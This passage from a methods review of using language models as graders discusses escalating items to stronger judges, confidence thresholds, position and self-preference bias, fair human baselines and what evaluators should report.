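4. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the item stays ungraded.

The procedure grades more items if the judge's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Judges tend to be overconfident, so Jung and colleagues had the judge grade each item five times, each time simulating a different person based on a few of that person's earlier choices, and averaged the probabilities. Confidence fell if the simulated people disagreed. On one dataset, this more than halved GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

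On a set of summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. The procedure graded 55.7% of the items and reached the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Treating GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities as accurate reached the target in only 42% of splits. On data from Chatbot Arena users, the procedure graded 79.1% of the items with over 80% agreement, and two much cheaper models did 88.1% of that grading.

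Ungraded items are a problem when ranking systems because they tend to be the close comparisons, which can decide the order of two similar systems. The guarantee also covers agreement across all accepted items, so agreement could still be higher for one system than for another.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), every item gets a verdict because the stronger judge's decision is always final. The decision model Jev read each pair of responses in both orders, and its confidence was the probability of its preferred response, averaged over the two orders. On 96 labelled pairs, the researchers looked for the lowest confidence threshold that kept accuracy no more than two points below GPT-6 Astra's. They chose 0.9 and then applied it to 1,610 new pairs.

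| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| Jev with escalation to Astra | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Astra alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Share escalated | 25% | 65% | 31.5% |
| Cost compared with Astra alone | 27% | 67% | 41% |

Jev does well when the better answer is clear from the text and badly when it has to work something out, as in maths or coding. JudgeBench contains many items that require this, so Jev was less confident there and escalated more of them. Escalation can beat Astra alone because Jev sometimes gets an item right that Astra gets wrong. However, some of escalation's lead on RewardBench may be due to faulty labels. When a person checked a sample of items on which the two judges disagreed, they sided with Astra on 17 and with Jev on 5.

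Subramanian found a similar contrast using a decision model as the cheap judge and Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger one. On LLMBar, which tests how well judges recognise whether a response follows instructions, escalating 17% of items to Opus matched Opus's own accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, escalating 41% gave 91.5% and escalating 60% gave 92.3%, both below Opus's 94.4%.

### Setting the threshold

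The right threshold depends on the task and on the stronger judge. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, they chose a threshold of 0.7 based on the same 96 labels. This threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, because only a third of the labelled pairs came from JudgeBench.

Choosing the threshold by its measured accuracy led to a loss of more than two points in 40% to 50% of simulations, regardless of the number of labels. Allowing for sampling error, as Jung and colleagues do, reduced that share to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to under 1%.

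Li and colleagues then tried this stricter method on two new sets of difficult pairs, with 100 labels for each. Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than Astra on these pairs. The method escalated 74% of the 570 test pairs and matched Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

### Errors that escalation misses

Escalating every doubtful item still leaves confident errors in place, because they never reach the stronger judge. When the worse response was the more elaborately written one, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. This can affect a ranking, since a few extra wrongly passed answers can erase a small lead.

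On some tasks, a grader's confidence doesn't help identify its errors. When Jev had to spot false claims in general prose without a reference text, it was right only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was just as high when it was wrong as when it was right. GPT-5.4 was right 56% of the time, so escalating to it would have achieved little.

Escalation also can't fix errors that the stronger judge shares. Astra made 15 of Jev's 75 errors on the full JudgeBench set. Escalation helps only if the more expensive model is better at the task. When Ding sent questions with low agreement to larger models, at most 36% of answers were correct, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini on its own.

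The accuracy figures for Jev are for single verdicts. A ranking can also go wrong if two systems' answers are escalated at different rates. Suppose the cheap judge scores the answers it doesn't escalate five points too high on average, and the stronger judge makes no errors. A system with 20% of its answers escalated would score four points too high overall, and one with 60% escalated would score two points too high. An evaluator can check for this by having the stronger judge also grade a random sample of the answers that the cheap judge graded confidently. The evaluator can then see errors that the threshold lets through and use the sample to correct each system's score.

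## How do evaluators test a grader, and what should they report?

A grader is *reliable* if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again, and *valid* if that verdict is right. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high are reliable but not valid. Running a grader several times on the same output tests only its reliability, so an evaluator also has to compare its verdicts with a reference to test its validity.

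*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes) tested the reliability and validity of 21 judges from nine providers. The judges gave about 541,000 verdicts on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. MT-Bench uses human preference as the reference, while JudgeBench and RewardBench use pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Seventeen of the judges also graded the same items several times at temperature zero.

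Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of these judges on MT-Bench, with a test–retest score of 0.99, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. But swapping the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts, and it favoured one position more than any other judge did. Swapping changed 18% of Minimax M2.7's verdicts. Minimax hardly favoured either position and was the least repeatable judge, so those changes were probably mostly noise. Showing each pair in both orders cancels Qwen's position bias, but Minimax's noise averages out only over more verdicts. Evaluators need both the repeat test and the swap test to tell position bias from noise.

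A judge's validity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, and more than half of the judges moved at least four places between the benchmarks. Part of this movement comes from near ties on MT-Bench, where the kappas of the judges in second to fifteenth place differed by only 0.05. Near ties don't fully explain Llama's fall, because its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for the best judge. Llama predicted people's preferences about as well as most of the other judges but was much worse at recognising correct answers.

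A grader that agrees weakly with people on single items can still rank the options being compared in the same order as they do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges and three trained law students rate GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges were internally consistent but agreed only weakly with the students, so Raina and colleagues call them reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Yet the judges and students ranked the study's three prompts in the same order for comprehensiveness, and also for conciseness. Two random rankings of three prompts would match one time in six, so this is only modest evidence that the judges could have been used to choose the prompt.

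### Agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of items, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the two measures to chance agreement and warn that a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48.

The two figures don't seem to cover the same items. The agreement figure leaves out every item that people called a tie. With three possible labels and a chance rate of one third, which the paper assumes, correcting 85% for chance would give

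$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of 0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67, or about 65%. This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on MT-Bench with ties included. About 20 points of the 37-point gap therefore come from including ties, and 17 from correcting for chance.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, but the paper says they raise it and uses this to explain MT-Bench's large gap. Chance agreement is one third with three equally common labels and one half with two, yet the average gap was 39 points on MT-Bench, which has three labels, and 10 on RewardBench, which has two.

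For a ranking, it matters whether the judge's verdicts on these ties are random or favour one system, and neither 85% nor 0.48 would show that. Agreement and kappa can be compared only if they are calculated on the same items. A table of the judge's verdicts on the items that humans judged as wins, losses and ties would show more than either measure.

### Tests that change the input

Evaluators often test a grader by altering its input and checking how the verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same when they swap the order of two answers, reword the grading prompt or add blank lines, but it should change when they remove a necessary step or reverse a conclusion. Evaluators need both kinds of test because a grader that approved every output would pass the first kind without detecting any errors.

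The order of the answers matters even when an evaluator only wants to measure accuracy. One standard way of loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to avoid this. They also found that judges were more sensitive to order on harder items. On average, swapping the answers changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it changed 8% and 25%. A stability test on easy items can therefore underestimate how often order affects verdicts on hard ones.

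Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe free software from the research organisation RAND that automates such tests:

1. A language model rewrites a sample of outputs. Some rewrites reverse the correct verdict, while others keep the meaning and change the wording, length or layout.
2. A second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one.
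3. The judge grades the rewrites, along with exact duplicates that test its repeatability.
4. The software reports how often the judge gave the expected verdict for each type of change.

It can also edit the transcript of an AI agent's work so that the agent breaks a rule, or so that it no longer does. In a trial on 16 transcripts of each kind from AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the inserted violations and three other judges each caught 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed four of the 16 corrected transcripts, while the other judges each failed one. Differences of three transcripts could easily be due to chance. The tests are also not fully automatic, since people had to repair 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations, partly because the model writing them tended to avoid producing harmful behaviour.

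On two of the three text benchmarks, the judges scored lowest when only blank lines, spaces or indentation had changed. These scores don't necessarily mean that layout affected the verdicts, because the software counts a verdict as wrong whenever it differs from the expected label. A judge whose verdict already differed from the label before the change would fail the test even if the new layout had no effect. Comparing the verdicts before and after the change would show whether the layout affected them.

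Rewriting a text can also change what the judge is supposed to measure. In one benchmark of school essays graded for writing quality, the judge had to give a paraphrased essay the same grade as the original. But if GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase was better written than the pupil's essay, a higher grade might have been right. The cheap Llama Maverick tended to be the most reliable judge, but each text benchmark had only ten original items, so this result is a reason to test it further rather than to choose it.

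Norman and colleagues recommend that evaluators do at least four things before using a judge: report a chance-corrected measure, swap the order of the answers, repeat each verdict at least three times, and test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. If the judge's verdicts are highly repeatable, evaluators should also check that it isn't strongly biased towards one position. These checks are sensible, but a judge could pass them all and still rank two systems in the wrong order, because none of them compares its errors on one system with its errors on the other.

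### Estimating the grader's bias along with the result

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a method that makes this comparison. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one regression to all the scores, from people and judges alike, and estimate the effects of the grader and the system together. For one judge, one human grader and two systems, such a model can be written as

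$$\varphi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g + \beta_2 s + \beta_3\, g s$$

Here *g* is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, and *s* is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. The result φ is a position on a continuous quality scale. The program also estimates the cut-off points that divide this scale into the scores 1 to 10, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 8 to 9.

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more lenient the judge is overall, which doesn't affect the ranking. The last term, the *interaction*, measures whether the judge's leniency depends on the system. Putting in the values of *g* and *s* gives A's lead over B under each grader:

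$$\text{human: } 2(\beta_2 - \beta_3) \qquad \text{judge: } 2(\beta_2 + \beta_3)$$

The two graders rank the models differently when β₃ is larger in absolute value than β₂. For example, if β₂ is 0.2 and β₃ is −0.3, A leads by 1.0 under the human and trails by 0.2 under the judge. An evaluator who leaves out the interaction assumes it is zero, and so can't detect the kind of bias that changes rankings.

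The same regression can include answer length, item difficulty or several graders of each type. It gives a range of plausible values for every effect, which helps evaluators distinguish failing to find a bias from showing that any bias is too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing in advance a range of differences small enough to ignore, such as −0.18 to 0.18 on the φ scale, and treating two graders as equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies inside it. A later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also simulates how well judges and people would agree if the estimated biases were removed.

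All the examples in both papers use simulated data, so they show how to use the method but not how large real judges' biases are. The method also needs human scores for both systems, and more verdicts from the judge can't replace them. With few human scores, the interval for β₃ will be wide, just as Fiedler's comparison of error rates failed to detect a difference that mattered. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency, NIST, applies related statistical models to a different question, how uncertain the scores of 22 language models are on three benchmarks.

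### What is a fair human yardstick?

People disagree with one another, so evaluators often ask whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can easily favour the judge. Researchers commonly measure the judge's agreement with the median of several human ratings, then compare it with the agreement between individual raters. A median is less noisy than a single rating, so the judge has an easier target than the human raters.

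A fairer test removes one rater at a time and compares that person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. The table shows how this changes two results. One is for ratings of code readability, and the other is for ratings of how well commit messages, programmers' notes describing a change to their code, explain the reason for the change. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and ordered scores.

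| | Code readability, all items | Commit messages, contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the human median | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Human raters with one another | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| One human with the median of the others | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Under the usual comparison, Mistral Large appears to judge readability better than people do, and GPT-4 appears to do much better than people on the commit messages that people disagreed about. Under the fairer comparison, Mistral Large does worse than people, though not significantly, and GPT-4's lead shrinks to 0.06, which could be due to chance.

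Selecting contested items also skews the comparison. Choosing items because certain raters disagree on them lowers those raters' agreement, which makes anyone outside the group look better. On short descriptions of code that the three raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo beat even the fairer yardstick by 0.43. He and colleagues then had a human play the part of the judge. They removed one rater, counted a description as contested if the other two disagreed, and compared the removed rater with those two. This human "judge" led by 0.48 on descriptions of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo, scored in the same way, led by 0.26 and 0.30.

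When all items were included, people agreed with one another more closely than with the best judge from the original studies in all nine comparisons, and eight of the differences were significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement*. For each item, let *C* be the average distance between two people's ratings, *D* the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and *R* the distance expected from a random rating. Then

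$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\, R_i - C_i)$$

A judge that rates at random gets about 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. Suppose that all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common and three people give an answer a 5. Then *C* is 0, *R* is 2 and the item has a weight of 2. A judge that gives the answer a 4 has a *D* of 1, which is halfway between random rating and human agreement. If the three people give 1, 3 and 5 instead, their ratings are further from each other than random ratings would be from theirs, so the item gets no weight.

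This weighting is better suited to testing single verdicts than to testing a ranking of close systems, because the contested items can determine their order. For a ranking, the equivalent standard is how well one person's ranking of the systems matches the panel's. The study of the 1999 question-answering contest used this standard when it compared an automatic grader with single human judges.

### BenGER's six judges

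*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports much more about its judge than most benchmarks do. It tests legal reasoning in German law, and its main judge, the low-cost GPT-5.4-mini, grades each solution from 0 to 100 using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Five other judges also graded the solutions that 12 systems wrote for a set of 15 exam cases. Three human reviewers graded 15 of the model-written solutions without knowing who had written them. In the table, tau compares each judge's ranking with the main judge's, the pass rate is the average share of solutions with at least 50 points, and the last column is the judge's average score minus the reviewers'.

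| Judge | Top system | Tau | Pass rate | Difference from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (main judge) | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 62% | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.85 | 58% | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.85 | 71% | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.84 | 59% | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 74% | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 88% | +16.7 |

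Nagl and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking is stable holds for the broad order. A tau of 0.79 means that seven of the 66 pairs changed places. But the top system changed under two of the five alternative judges, and pass rates ranged from 58% to 88% depending on the judge. Subtracting each judge's difference from the reviewers narrowed that range to 46–62%. First place is also uncertain under the main judge alone, because the three leaders were within 2.7 points of each other and each score had a margin of error of about five points or more.

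The published scores also contain a possible case of self-preference. GPT-5.4-mini was both a judge and one of the 12 systems graded, and it scored its own solutions 2.5 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro's. All five other judges scored DeepSeek's higher, by 5 to 11 points. Nagl and colleagues argue that favouritism towards a provider's own models is limited because the overall order hardly changes between judges. However, the correlation between judges over 12 systems can stay high even when one judge misplaces a pair, and this pair is easy to spot by comparing the judges' scores.

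Gemini 3.1 Pro's leniency also depended on who wrote the solution. It scored model-written solutions 18 points higher than the reviewers did, but solutions written by people, some of them with AI help, only 7 points higher. Using it to compare the two groups would therefore have favoured the models by about 11 points. GPT-5.4-mini's average differed from the reviewers' by less than a point for both groups. This supports using it as the main judge, although 15 model-written solutions are too few to rule out a bias of several points.

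The figures in BenGER's abstract are less representative than those in its tables. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers and a kappa of 0.60, both for human-written solutions. For model-written solutions, which the leaderboard ranks, the correlation was 0.64 and kappa was 0.40.

The same applies to a test of whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. The test compares the judge with each of five reviewers in turn, measuring how often each comes closer to the remaining reviewers' grades. To allow for the judge's lower cost, the judge only has to show that it comes closer at most 15 percentage points less often than the reviewer does. It passes if it shows this against at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five on human-written solutions and none on model-written ones. With only 7 to 11 model-written solutions per reviewer,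 the test had little power to show that the judge was good enough on them. Nagl and colleagues describe the pass on human-written solutions as a promising direction rather than an established result.

### Other reporting practice

Other evaluations report different parts of this evidence. *Magis-Bench* reports rankings from several judges but no human grades. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model, plots 95% confidence intervals for success rates at developing software exploits, but such intervals usually leave out grading errors.

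Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. In July, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results, including how large a lead has to be before anyone should act on it.

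### What to report

The most useful addition to a typical report is the grader's error rate for each system, because it can reveal a bias that changes their ranking, but estimating it precisely takes many labels. Suppose 100 correct answers are labelled for each of two systems, and the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it marks correct) is about 90%. The difference between the two sensitivities then has a margin of error of about eight points. For systems that are 80% accurate, that alone could hide a bias of almost seven points in the gap between their scores. Reporting the error rates with intervals shows readers which leads are too small to confirm with the available labels.

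Some of the other items take almost no effort to report. Providers can change a hosted model without notice, and they gave Nagl and colleagues no exact version numbers for BenGER, so the team recorded the model names and the dates of the runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also counts traceability as part of a judge's reliability. Others should be able to trace how the judge reached its results, including which verdicts the software could not read and how it handled them. The handling of unreadable verdicts can affect the outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no readable score for two of BenGER's 30 human-written solutions, and when Nagl and colleagues left those two out for every judge, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against four reviewers instead of three.

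| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The reference: who or what supplied it, for how many items, and how well one held-out person agrees with the rest | High agreement with a weak or unsuitable reference, or an unfair comparison with people |
| The grader's exact version, prompt, settings and date | A change in scores that comes from the grader and not the systems |
| The items behind each agreement figure, with the numbers of ties and unreadable verdicts | Agreement that looks high because difficult items are missing |
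| Verdicts in both orders and on repeated runs | A preference for one position, or random variation between runs |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals | A bias towards one system that can reverse the order |
| The order of close pairs, reported separately | A high rank correlation that comes from easy pairs |
| Intervals for gaps and ranks, and whether they allow for grading errors | A lead that is due to luck, or an interval that covers only part of the uncertainty |
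| The ranking and pass rates under a grader from another provider | A result that depends on one grader's preferences or strictness |
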